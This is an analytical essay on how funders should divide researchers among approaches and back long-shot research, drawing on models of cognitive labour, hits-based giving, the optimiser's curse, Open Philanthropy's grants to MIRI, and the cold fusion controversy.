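Science's reward system is harsher than an equal lottery. Under the *priority rule*, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit, and a rival who was a week behind gets almost none. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this apparently unfair rule as a way to allocate researchers among programmes for society's benefit. Society usually gains little when a second team discovers the same thing, so it makes sense to reward only the first. Researchers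 who expect to come second then have a reason to work on something else.

Ideally, credit would match how much each person adds to the community's chance of success. In the example, the tenth person on the favoured approach would earn 0.019 for staying and 0.04 for switching to the other, and self-interest alone would lead the group to put eight people on the favoured approach and two on the other. But nobody can observe these contributions, whereas hiring committees can see who published first.

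Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, later examined how the priority rule can fail to spread scientists across approaches as it should. Competition can also lower the quality of research, which the ten-researcher example leaves out. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, model scientists who decide which project to enter and how long to work on it before publishing. In their model, the projects with the most potential attract the most entrants, who spend less time getting the work right because they are more afraid that a rival will publish first. Hill and Stein tested this in structural biology, where a public databank let them follow several teams racing to solve the same structure. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, the more competitive races produced more rushed and lower-quality work. If the same happens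 elsewhere, adding people to a fashionable approach can make its results worse as well as redundant.

### Letting someone else take the risk

Scientists have another reason not to test unlikely ideas, even if they care nothing about prizes. Suppose a laboratory must give up 3 units of output to test an unpopular method, and the published result is worth 1 unit to each of ten laboratories, including the one that ran the test. The result is worth 10 units in total, but the laboratory that runs the test gives up 3 and gets only 1 back, so each would prefer that another do it.

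Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated this free-rider problem in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*. Their scientists face a bandit problem, in which they repeatedly choose between methods with unknown success rates and learn about a method only when somebody tries it. They mostly use whichever method looks best, but occasionally experiment with another. When they choose for themselves how often to experiment, they do it less than would be best for the group, because they can learn from other people's experiments.

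Free-riding would persist even if everyone could see who worked hard, unlike the problem Gross and Bergstrom describe. The obvious remedy is for a funder who cares about the whole field's results to pay for the experiment. But Kummerfeld and Zollman claim only that encouraging unpopular, risky science would improve results in some situations, and the funder would still have to decide which unpopular method to support.

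### Searching without a map

So far the researchers have had a list of possible approaches, but in early work on a new threat they may not know what the approaches are. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represented this situation as a landscape in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Each point is a way of studying a topic, including the question, the instruments and the methods, and its height is the importance of what researchers would learn by using it. The landscape has two hills on a flat plain. Scientists start at scattered points on the plain and move to neighbouring points, but they cannot see the hills from a distance.

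Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Some move towards better approaches and ignore what others have done. "Followers" prefer the best neighbouring approach that somebody has already tried. "Mavericks" avoid approaches that others have tried. Groups of mavericks explored far more of the valuable approaches than groups of followers, who often got stuck, and adding a few mavericks to a group of followers made the whole group more productive. The result seemed to give funders a good reason to seek out mavericks.

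In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015), Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors behind the original conclusions and argued that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best way to search. On more complicated landscapes, where changing one part of an approach alters the value of the other parts, they also found reason to doubt that learning from other scientists helps much.

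Johanna Thoma raised a different objection in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015). Taken at face value, Weisberg and Muldoon's results imply that everyone should be a maverick, which leaves no division of labour. She attributed this to unrealistic assumptions about how scientists move between approaches and what they do near others' work. In her model, "explorers" look for approaches unlike anyone else's, while "extractors" work close to what others have done without repeating it. A mixture of the two can do better than either alone, provided scientists know enough about one another's work and can change approach enough to use that knowledge. A community of specialists who can't change methods, or who never read each other's papers, gets little benefit from having both types.

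Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, also found that a mix of researchers helps, using a simulation without hills. A community tries to discover which of 14 statistical models generated its data. One type of scientist makes small changes to the current consensus, another tests its limits by adding interactions between variables, and a maverick ignores it and picks any of the 14 at random. In some runs, a fourth type repeats the previous experiment. Innovative research found the true model sooner, but a community also has to stay with that model after finding it, and a mixed population did best across the several goals. The maverick's job is unusually easy in this simulation, because a random guess is right one time in 14, far more often than in most sciences.

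Data on real careers fit the idea of local search. In *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023) mapped millions of papers by the similarity of their text and traced the careers of 180,339 computer scientists on it. Most moves were short, and 24% of consecutive papers stayed in the same small area, compared with 18% when the order of each scientist's papers was shuffled. Scientists who ranged more widely had less impact on average but produced more *disruptive* papers, which later authors cite instead of the older work behind them. The map records where scientists worked but not how valuable each area is, and nobody knows what they would have found in the empty areas.

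*Sails and Anchors* (Pelletier and Wirtz, 2023), a study of biomedical papers, gives some support to mixing generalists and specialists. It measured how varied each author's earlier work was and found that the most disruptive papers came from teams with a substantial share of both, while teams made up mostly of specialists tended to consolidate existing work. Good teams may attract both kinds of people, so this doesn't prove that adding a generalist to a specialist team would help. But it does make it less likely that a funder must choose between generalists and specialists.

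### Should researchers talk to each other less?

March found that organisations learned more when their members adopted the official view slowly. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in a model of scientists who run experiments. The scientists choose between two methods, use the one that currently looks better, and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. In one arrangement everyone sees all the results, while in another the scientists form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results.

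Researchers in the ring take longer to agree but more often settle on the better method. A good method can, by chance, produce poor results in its first few trials. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon the method, and no one will run the further trials that could correct the mistake. In the ring, poor results spread slowly, so someone is usually still trying the method when its results improve. Zollman found that stubbornness can also preserve diversity for long enough, but a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take far too long to agree.

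*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) recounts how scientists had considered both stomach acid and bacteria as causes of peptic ulcers until an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few people persisted, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. The paper uses the case to argue that varied groups of AI agents will make more breakthroughs than a single powerful system. For a funder of human researchers, it illustrates how one misleading result can harm a field when everyone trusts it.

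*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested Zollman's finding by rerunning the simulation with a wider range of settings. Poor communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, each experiment produced little data, or the two methods were almost equally good. In easier cases, well-connected communities were about as reliable and much faster. The paper concluded that advising scientists to communicate less is a bad idea in general.

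Existential risk research has few people and little data, so it is closer to the hard cases than most sciences are. Even so, keeping researchers apart would be a poor way to protect a neglected idea, because it slows down every other result in the field, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal methods does little harm. A funder can get the same protection with less delay by paying a few people to stay with the unpopular method while everyone continues to share results.

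### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Dividing researchers by marginal returns requires estimating how much each extra person adds. For a question such as how to make advanced AI safe, informed people could disagree about the total work required by a factor of a thousand. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to proceed in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014).

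Suppose an approach will eventually succeed, but the work required could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. If nobody can narrow that down, it is reasonable to give a 25% probability to each tenfold range: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000 and 10,000 to 100,000. Increasing total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds as much to the probability of success as increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000, so returns are roughly logarithmic.

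This favours neglected approaches. If two approaches seem equally valuable, but one has had 100 years of unsuccessful work and the other 1,000, the first has three possible ranges left and the second has two. The first therefore has a one-in-three chance of succeeding within the next 900 years of work, and the second has an even chance within the next 9,000. Per year of work, the neglected approach is almost seven times as likely to succeed.

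Logarithmic returns also change how a large community should divide. If each approach has logarithmic returns scaled by its promise, the best policy is to assign researchers in proportion to promise. With weights of 0.7 and 0.2, ten researchers should split about eight and two, as in the earlier example. But a hundred should split 78 to 22, whereas the earlier formula gave 53 to 47. The results differ for the larger group because, with logarithmic returns, the more promising approach never comes close to being exhausted.

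The logarithmic model breaks down near zero effort, where it makes the first hour of work on any idea infinitely valuable and ignores the minimum team size an idea may need. Neglect can also be evidence against an idea. If dozens of competent people each spent an afternoon on an approach and dropped it, the few recorded researcher-years understate what the field knows about it. An approach that has received a tenth of the usual effort is a better choice for the next researcher only if it is more than about a tenth as promising as the usual approach, and many neglected ideas are less promising than that.

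### Ten simulated years of exploring

A community can divide its researchers well between approaches and then lose that balance if the people on the unlikely ones can't make a living. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Utopia*, studied this with language models acting as researchers, reviewers and funders. Over ten simulated years, each researcher chooses topics, submits papers, applies for grants and pays for research from a budget, and leaves if the money runs out. The simulated researchers select real papers that fit their topic and submit those instead of writing their own.

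"Explorers" prefer topics far from their earlier work, "cautious explorers" often move to nearby topics, and "exploiters" mostly stay where they are. In one set of runs, journal and conference reviewers accepted 29.8% of explorers' papers, compared with 37.2% for cautious explorers and 39.2% for exploiters. Explorers were at first more likely than the others to remain active, but by year ten 41.1% of them were still active in the largest worlds, compared with about 53% of the other two groups.

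Jin and colleagues then compared worlds that differed only in their mix of researchers. Where three in five were explorers, research initially covered topics more evenly, but these worlds then lost more people and were less diverse over the decade than worlds where three in five were cautious explorers. The gap was small, averaging less than 0.02 a year on a scale from 0 to 1 for how evenly research was spread. Worlds dominated by exploiters scored 0.11 lower than the cautious ones, so too little exploration seems to have reduced diversity far more than too much did.

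The simulation is weak evidence about how real careers go. Its rules for when researchers run out of money are assumptions, and language models may judge unusual work differently from human reviewers. O'Connor's risky labs could spread because the most successful ones trained successors, whereas the largest worlds here shrank from 5,000 researchers to about 2,530. The simulation also defines diversity only as an even spread across 53 existing topics, and its researchers cannot discover new ones. The practical point still holds, because it depends little on the model. A two-year grant for an idea that takes eight years to show results may add some diversity for two years and then end the researcher's career.

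### What a funder can use

No foundation knows exactly how likely an approach is to be sound, and the right decision can depend on that number. In the ten-researcher example, the alternative deserves its first researcher only if its chance of being sound is above about 9%, but experts who doubt an idea can rarely say whether they mean 5% or 20%. Such mistakes do fairly little harm in the example. Ignoring an alternative that really has a 20% chance lowers the community's probability of success by about 3 percentage points, and assigning two people to one that really has a 5% chance lowers it by about 2.4 points.

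A bigger difficulty is that Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise a correct answer when someone finds it. That is reasonable for the structure of a molecule, but to extend the argument to rival theories he has to make what he calls a "very optimistic assumption", that any theory which overcomes all its problems is true. Researchers who estimate the chance of human extinction may never get a result that settles which method was right. A second approach still helps them, because disagreement between methods can reveal an error, but the formulas don't measure that benefit. The formulas also can't assign people to an approach nobody has thought of, and in the example there is a 10% chance that the answer lies in one.

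The main lesson funders can take from the models is to ask of each grant what one more person would add to the approach, given who already works on it, rather than whether the approach is the most promising. To answer that, a funder needs to know what other funders are doing. Suppose two foundations each pay for five of the ten researchers, and each divides its own five as if nobody else were working on the problem. Five is too few to split, so both foundations put everyone on the favourite, and all ten end up there. If the foundations compare plans before making the grants, they can put two people on the alternative.

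## Hits-based funding: paying for many failures to get a few successes

In the ten-researcher example, a solution was worth the same whichever approach produced it. Hits-based funders look for projects where success would be worth far more than usual, and they accept that most will fail. Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for this in 2016 as head of Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A shorter version of Karnofsky's argument, *Hits-Based Giving*, appeared under the new name.

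Both versions start from the same example. One $1 million grant would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both grants have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so the funder rates them equally. Karnofsky would even fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

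Karnofsky bases his preference for risk on three claims beyond this example, which does not itself favour risk. He claims that some of philanthropy's greatest successes began as long shots, that donors can take risks which governments and companies avoid, and that giving resembles the kinds of investing in which a few winners earn most of the profit.

He thought any rule that would have excluded the greatest successes imaginable was a bad rule for finding hits, so he wouldn't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement when choosing grants. He also accepted that some grants would come through friends. He shared a house with people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and he feared that excluding their ideas would make him miss some of his best opportunities.

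Karnofsky admitted that a hits-based funder would often look overconfident and underinformed, and might in fact be both. A bad idea would probably also have thin evidence and sceptical experts. His main safeguard was to rely on staff who know a subject deeply, and he considered it a bad sign if no expert at all agreed with them.

### What twenty grants change

A grant with a 10% chance of success will probably fail. If a funder makes twenty such grants and their outcomes are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 88%.

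Twenty safe grants would prevent 10,000 deaths, though, so the risky ones need two hits to do as well. They have a 39% chance of falling short, a 29% chance of matching the safe grants and a 32% chance of beating them.

With more grants, the total becomes more predictable relative to its size, though the average stays at 500 deaths prevented per grant. The standard deviation, or typical spread of results around their average, is three times the expected total for one grant, two-thirds of it for twenty and about a fifth for two hundred. Someone who cared only about expected value would be as happy with one risky grant as with a safe one with the same average result. A portfolio still helps in practice, because donors and staff may lose patience with a programme that never succeeds, and a funder can't learn much from a single grant about which kinds of bet succeed.

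These figures also depend on the grants being independent. Suppose all twenty rest on one assumption about how companies will build advanced AI that has an even chance of being right. Each grant has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one hit falls from 88% to 49%. A foundation whose staff, advisers and grantees all share a view of the future is therefore less diversified than it appears from its list of grants.

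### Successes chosen because they succeeded

Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops for poor countries, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill. Coefficient Giving adds Jonas Salk's work on the polio vaccine, which the charity March of Dimes funded despite scepticism from scientists. Popular accounts credit the Green Revolution with saving a billion people from starvation. If even a small part of that is true, that one success could make up for a huge number of failed grants.

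But people remember these cases because they worked. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that this may bias the sample, but says he didn't pick his examples from a vast field, since each of these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the subject. A short list limits the number of donors, but the success rate depends on how many grants they and others like them made, and he doesn't know how many failed.

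It is also unclear whether the successes looked unlikely at the time. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that uses the pill as an example, acknowledges that there is no record of McCormick calling it a long shot. According to *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the activist Margaret Sanger had the idea, the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had a research team, and they needed $40,000. The project was unpopular, but its chances of scientific success may have been good.

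A fairer test would compare a set of ambitious projects, including disappointing ones, with a proven alternative. In 2018 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared research on seven vaccines with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. According to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, three of the vaccines were more cost-effective than the nets, but only about twice as cost-effective if 60% of people were vaccinated. Full eradication of smallpox did up to 30 times better than the nets. The other four vaccines did considerably worse, and the least cost-effective was 40 times worse. Different assumptions could change the ranking.

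Karnofsky didn't think that riskier projects would always be better. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he explained that Open Philanthropy had stayed out of global health because GiveWell, a charity evaluator he had co-founded, already recommended excellent options there. He wasn't sure that years of research would uncover anything riskier and better. Global health has options such as bed nets, whose measured results a speculative project has to beat. Existential risk research has no equivalent, so speculative projects are easier to argue for, but it is harder to tell whether the arguments are right.

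### Where venture capital differs

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, knowing that many will fail. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* reports that in funds that returned more than five times their investors' money, about a fifth of the deals produced 90% of the returns. These funds also made more losing investments than funds that returned two or three times the money. Their biggest winners returned about 70 times the original investment, compared with 20 times in average funds.

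These figures show that a fund can do very well despite many failures, but not that the typical investor gains by taking more risk, because the most striking figures come from the funds that did best. Picking the most successful funds as examples creates the same bias as picking the most successful philanthropists.

The analogy has other limits. Investors eventually find out what a company is worth, but a foundation that funds research on preventing a catastrophe may never learn whether the research helped, so it can't easily put more money into its winners or study how it found them. A donor also achieves very little by funding work that someone else would have funded anyway, whereas an investor still profits if the company succeeds. And a grant can do harm beyond the money wasted, while a shareholder can lose only the amount invested.

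A 2017 study by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan gives the analogy some support. It found that the impact of novel papers varied more than usual and that the successful ones were slow to gain recognition, so a foundation that judges its novel projects after three years may abandon some future hits. But more varied results don't necessarily have a higher average, and citations are a poor measure of how much a paper reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

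The philosopher Peter Vickers raises a different objection in *Expecting the unexpected in the search for extraterrestrial life*. Investors take risks because they can almost never get high returns with little risk, but Vickers argues that scientists sometimes can. His example is LUVOIR, a proposed space telescope that could photograph planets around other stars, perhaps including one like Earth. If the equipment works, the telescope would almost certainly produce important discoveries.

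Vickers considers what would happen if the James Webb Space Telescope spent one day in a hundred looking at planets chosen more or less at random. This exploratory bet would take time from targets that scientists have good reason to find interesting, such as the rocky planets around the star TRAPPIST-1, which might conceivably have life. He suggests checking first whether those planets have atmospheres and moving on to other promising targets if they don't. This plan could bring a very large reward, would produce useful data whatever happens, and would limit the telescope time lost if the planets prove disappointing.

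Vickers thinks this applies better to exploratory fields, where new instruments have opened up many things to look at, than to disputes between rival theories, such as the one over continental drift. Existential risk research includes both. A basic survey of which countries could feed themselves after a nuclear war might be cheap, safe and valuable, and a funder should probably pay for work like that before funding work on a theory most experts reject. His objection is weaker when nobody can see a safe route to an important answer, as with some questions about advanced AI.

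### Is risky work really neglected?

Coefficient Giving argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert support and obvious appeal has probably found funding already, so the best remaining opportunities will tend to look strange or uncertain. This is plausible as a tendency, but there are exceptions, and GiveWell exists to find them. It recommends charities with strong evidence behind them that can still use more money. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that such charities could prevent an infant's death for every few thousand dollars, which isn't far from the $2,000 per death prevented in his example of a safe grant.

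Evidence on whether research funders avoid risk is mixed. Reviewers in the medical school competition described earlier gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. NASA asked reviewers of 1,577 proposals in 2017 to mark those that were both high-risk and high-impact. They marked 10%, and NASA funded these at a higher rate than proposals overall (35% compared with 24%). One of its directors said this disproved the "myth" that such projects struggle to get money.

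Vickers suspects that many of the marked proposals weren't really risky. NASA's definition covered any proposal that tested novel or significant hypotheses with little precedent or preliminary data, even if theory gave scientists strong reason to expect a good result. He suggests checking how many of the funded projects fail, since a good number should if they were truly high-risk.

If all other donors adopted hits-based funding, risky ideas would no longer be neglected, and the advantage of looking for them would disappear. Karnofsky also warned that a project may lack funding because others had good reasons to reject it.

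### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In the later version of the argument, Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates of figures like the 500 and 5,000 lives are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and notes that failed bets can have real downsides. It therefore sees uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value.

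Estimates can be too optimistic even without wishful thinking. Suppose a funder compares ten equally good projects, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The project with the highest estimate is the one whose error was highest, and on average its estimate will be about 4.6 too high. This tendency for the best-looking option to be overestimated is called the *optimiser's curse*, and it is worst when the estimates are least reliable.

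The remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the funder would expect of a project before evaluating it in detail. Suppose the average project has a value of 0 and the true values of projects have a standard deviation of 1. If both the true values and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the corrected estimate is

estimate ÷ (1 + *s*²),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the error. A speculative project with an estimate of 5 and an error of 3 shrinks to 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. A well-studied project with an estimate of 1 and an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The project that looked five times better turns out to be the worse choice, and it would have needed an estimate above 8 to win.

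This result depends heavily on the normal prior, under which only about one project in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, so an estimate of 5 is almost certainly far too high. People who favour hits-based funding believe project values have a *heavy tail*, which means extreme values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose nine in ten projects follow the original distribution, but the tenth comes from a distribution with the same average and ten times the spread. The corrected estimates then change as follows.

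| Estimate | Error | Corrected, normal prior | Corrected, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 7.2 |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, the speculative project comes out slightly ahead of the well-studied one. An estimate of 10 shrinks by a little over a quarter, compared with nine-tenths under the normal prior, because an extraordinary project is now a more likely explanation for the estimate than an enormous mistake. So a funder who believes in heavy tails should still discount a moderately high estimate for a speculative project, but can take an extremely high one more seriously.

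Whether a field's projects have a heavy tail is an empirical question, and the available data are also subject to error. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* cites an analysis by Toby Ord in which the best global health intervention was 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Some of that gap may be error in the estimates. Brian Tomasik, whom the post also cites, thinks most charities probably don't differ by more than 10 to 100 times, partly because their indirect effects may matter more than the effects people measure. Existential risk research has no comparable data, so its funders have to guess how heavy the tail is.

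### The grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Open Philanthropy made one of its best-documented long-shot bets on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI (2024) recounts, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. One question in the programme was how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check.

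In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent papers and results that MIRI had picked, although the academics didn't see the fifth result because MIRI hadn't written it up. One Open Philanthropy staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme.

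Most reviewers found MIRI's work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for one paper. The advisers' discussion suggested that the total output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for making AI safe. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

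MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. The prediction may have been right, but it also meant that a bad review could hardly count against the programme. One piece of evidence in MIRI's favour was that Paul Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic.

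Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and gave $500,000. It thought its assessment could be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge such unusual research. It also valued having some researchers look for ways standard approaches to AI safety could fail, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on alignment. Staff felt they could have justified anything between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

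A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction". This was MIRI's answer to the question about mathematical statements, and the outside academics hadn't seen it in 2016. Its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

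This reasoning is hits-based because one well-qualified enthusiast can be enough for a funder seeking a small chance of great value. The optimiser's curse is also most dangerous here, since a funder who consults a dozen experts on a doubtful idea and gives the most weight to the most enthusiastic one will probably overrate it. Open Philanthropy had some protection because the reviewer was assessing a new result and had unusually strong credentials. It also had less reason to worry that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because it had already funded several other AI safety groups.

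Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, which brought the four grants to about $14.6 million. It described the pros and cons as basically unchanged and used a committee's combined judgements to set both amounts. In 2017 it had aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's money would cover roughly 60% of the institute's expected spending in 2020 and 2021.

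In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from Agent Foundations to a new, engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He wasn't referring to the work that the advisers had reviewed in 2016. But by 2024 MIRI thought alignment research anywhere was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had made policy and public communication its priorities.

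Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking. By then MIRI supported only a small amount of technical alignment research of its own. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026) reports that Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026. It names him, not Coefficient Giving, as the donor, so the gift doesn't show how the foundation now rates its earlier grants.

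As a bet on technical research, the grants look like a failure so far, since MIRI gave up on the programme it started in 2017 and does little technical work today. People who share its view of the danger might still call the grants a success, because they helped sustain an organisation that later brought its warnings to a large audience. Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that MIRI might do good in ways that were hard to predict. One disappointing research bet wouldn't discredit hits-based funding, since funders who use this approach expect most of their bets to fail.

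Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI shows how hard it can be to judge afterwards whether a bet succeeded. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said renewing its support after two years would probably require a stronger case for MIRI's existing research, impressive results from newer work, or some other new benefit. The last condition was so broad that a failed research programme could still have met it. Coefficient Giving now says it doesn't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like.

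## The unequal costs of ignoring a good idea and backing a bad one

Hits-based funders tolerate failures for the sake of rare successes. A related argument for unorthodox research compares two mistakes. If a foundation spends $1 million studying a threat that turns out not to exist, it loses $1 million. If it dismisses a real threat, or a remedy that would have worked, everyone alive could die and future generations might never exist. The *research-risk asymmetry* is this difference between the harm from ignoring a sound idea and the harm from pursuing a mistaken one.

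The philosopher Huw Price helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly for this reason. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted the centre to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined because of their poor reputation. They hoped Cambridge's good name would make it respectable to find out which of these risks deserved attention.

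### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

Price's main example is a possible remedy rather than a threat. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, had given off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that nuclear reactions were occurring at close to room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and "cold fusion" became a standard example of bad science, though a small community kept working on it.

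Price argues that cold fusion fell into a *reputation trap*, meaning that its reputation is so bad that scientists risk their own by taking it seriously. Outsiders stay away, and insiders can't repair the field's reputation because few respectable scientists will look at their evidence. He considers the usual justification for ignoring the field circular. Critics ignore new positive results because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, but they regard it as pseudoscience because attempts to reproduce it failed decades ago, and new results could overturn that verdict.

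A topic's bad reputation can also distort the research done on it. Bostrom (2011) points out in *Information Hazards* that when a topic attracts cranks, the most capable researchers may avoid it, or study it with needless formalism and expensive equipment because cranks can't easily copy those.

Price accepts that reputation is a useful form of quality control and that most wrongly rejected ideas are eventually accepted. But a delay of several decades could be disastrous if the idea concerns an approaching catastrophe. He sums up his principle as "High stakes/low bar". In 2016 a *New Scientist* editorial argued against public funding for cold fusion, saying there was still no compelling reason to think it would work. Price replied that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, as if a ship's captain should go full speed ahead just because nobody has proved that there are icebergs.

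In 2014, before Price had published anything on cold fusion, Google began funding the kind of investigation he wanted. It spent about $10 million on research at several universities, and in 2019 the team reported in *Nature* that it had found no evidence of cold fusion. The team couldn't rule cold fusion out, because it hadn't managed to create the conditions that might favour the effect most. Pursuing a probably mistaken idea had a modest cost in this case, and the work produced better instruments for measuring heat, which other energy researchers could use.

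Price's own predictions did less well. In 2015 he wrote favourably about two developers of cold fusion devices, the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi and the American company Brillouin Energy. He then bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years at least one of the two would have enough evidence to make its claims more likely than not to be true. Three physicists ruled in 2019 that he had lost, though they were more open to his weaker claim that the field deserved serious attention. Meanwhile, Rossi had sued his American backer, Industrial Heat, for refusing to pay him an $89 million success fee, and the two sides had settled. Price concedes that there was evidence of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with the company.

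Losing the bets doesn't refute Price's main argument, which requires only a small chance that cold fusion is real. But it suggests that someone who follows a neglected field closely, and sympathises with its outcasts, can overrate it. The Rossi affair also partly supports Price's case, because investors have fewer independent experts to consult when most scientists avoid a subject.

### How much evidence is enough?

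Philosophers had long argued that the evidence people demand should depend on how bad an error would be. The chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis is called *inductive risk*, a term that *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) credits to Carl Hempel. Richard Rudner had made the central argument in 1953. He thought that because no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist has to decide how much is enough, and should base that decision on how bad a mistake would be.

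Heather Douglas gives the example of research on whether dioxin, a toxic chemical, causes cancer in animals. With a lenient statistical standard, toxicologists will raise more false alarms, which lead to needless regulation and costs for industry. With a strict one, they will miss more real dangers, and people may fall ill. Douglas thinks toxicologists should weigh these harms when they set the standard. Similarly, emergency rooms investigate many harmless chest pains to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

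Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject this view. They argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values, and that using those values would encourage wishful thinking and make lasting agreement harder. They also separate judging whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient from making practical decisions.

That separation helps the case for funding unlikely ideas. Paying for a study is an action that doesn't require believing the hypothesis. A foundation could agree with *Nature*'s editors that cold fusion is "a probable pipe dream" and still pay someone to test it. So a funder can hold every claim to the same standard of evidence while letting the stakes influence which claims it investigates.

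### A threshold for pursuing an idea

Suppose that pursuing an idea brings a net benefit *B* if the idea is sound and a loss *C* if it is mistaken. If the probability that it is sound is *p*, the expected gain is *pB* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If backing a mistaken idea loses 1 unit of value and backing a sound one gains 1,000, an idea is worth backing when its chance of being sound is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. An idea that is 99.8% likely to be wrong is still worth backing, because its 0.2% chance of being sound is about twice that threshold.

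Price suggests that a 5% chance of success would justify serious attention to cold fusion. This is the break-even probability for an idea whose success would do 19 times as much good as its failure would do harm. He considers the figure generous to his critics, because a 5% chance of interesting new physics would be worth investigating even if it had nothing to do with energy.

But the formula compares pursuing an idea with doing nothing. A foundation that turns down an unorthodox proposal normally gives the money to another project, so funding the proposal also means losing what that other project would have achieved.

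### When both projects could prevent the same disaster

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two projects, each of which costs 1 unit and would bring a benefit of 1,000 units by preventing the same catastrophe. The orthodox project has a 0.5% chance of success and the heterodox one has a 0.2% chance. Both are above the 0.1% threshold, but the orthodox project has an expected net benefit of about 4 units and the heterodox one about 1. Raising the benefit to a million would multiply both projects' expected benefits by the same factor, so the foundation should still choose the one that is more likely to work.

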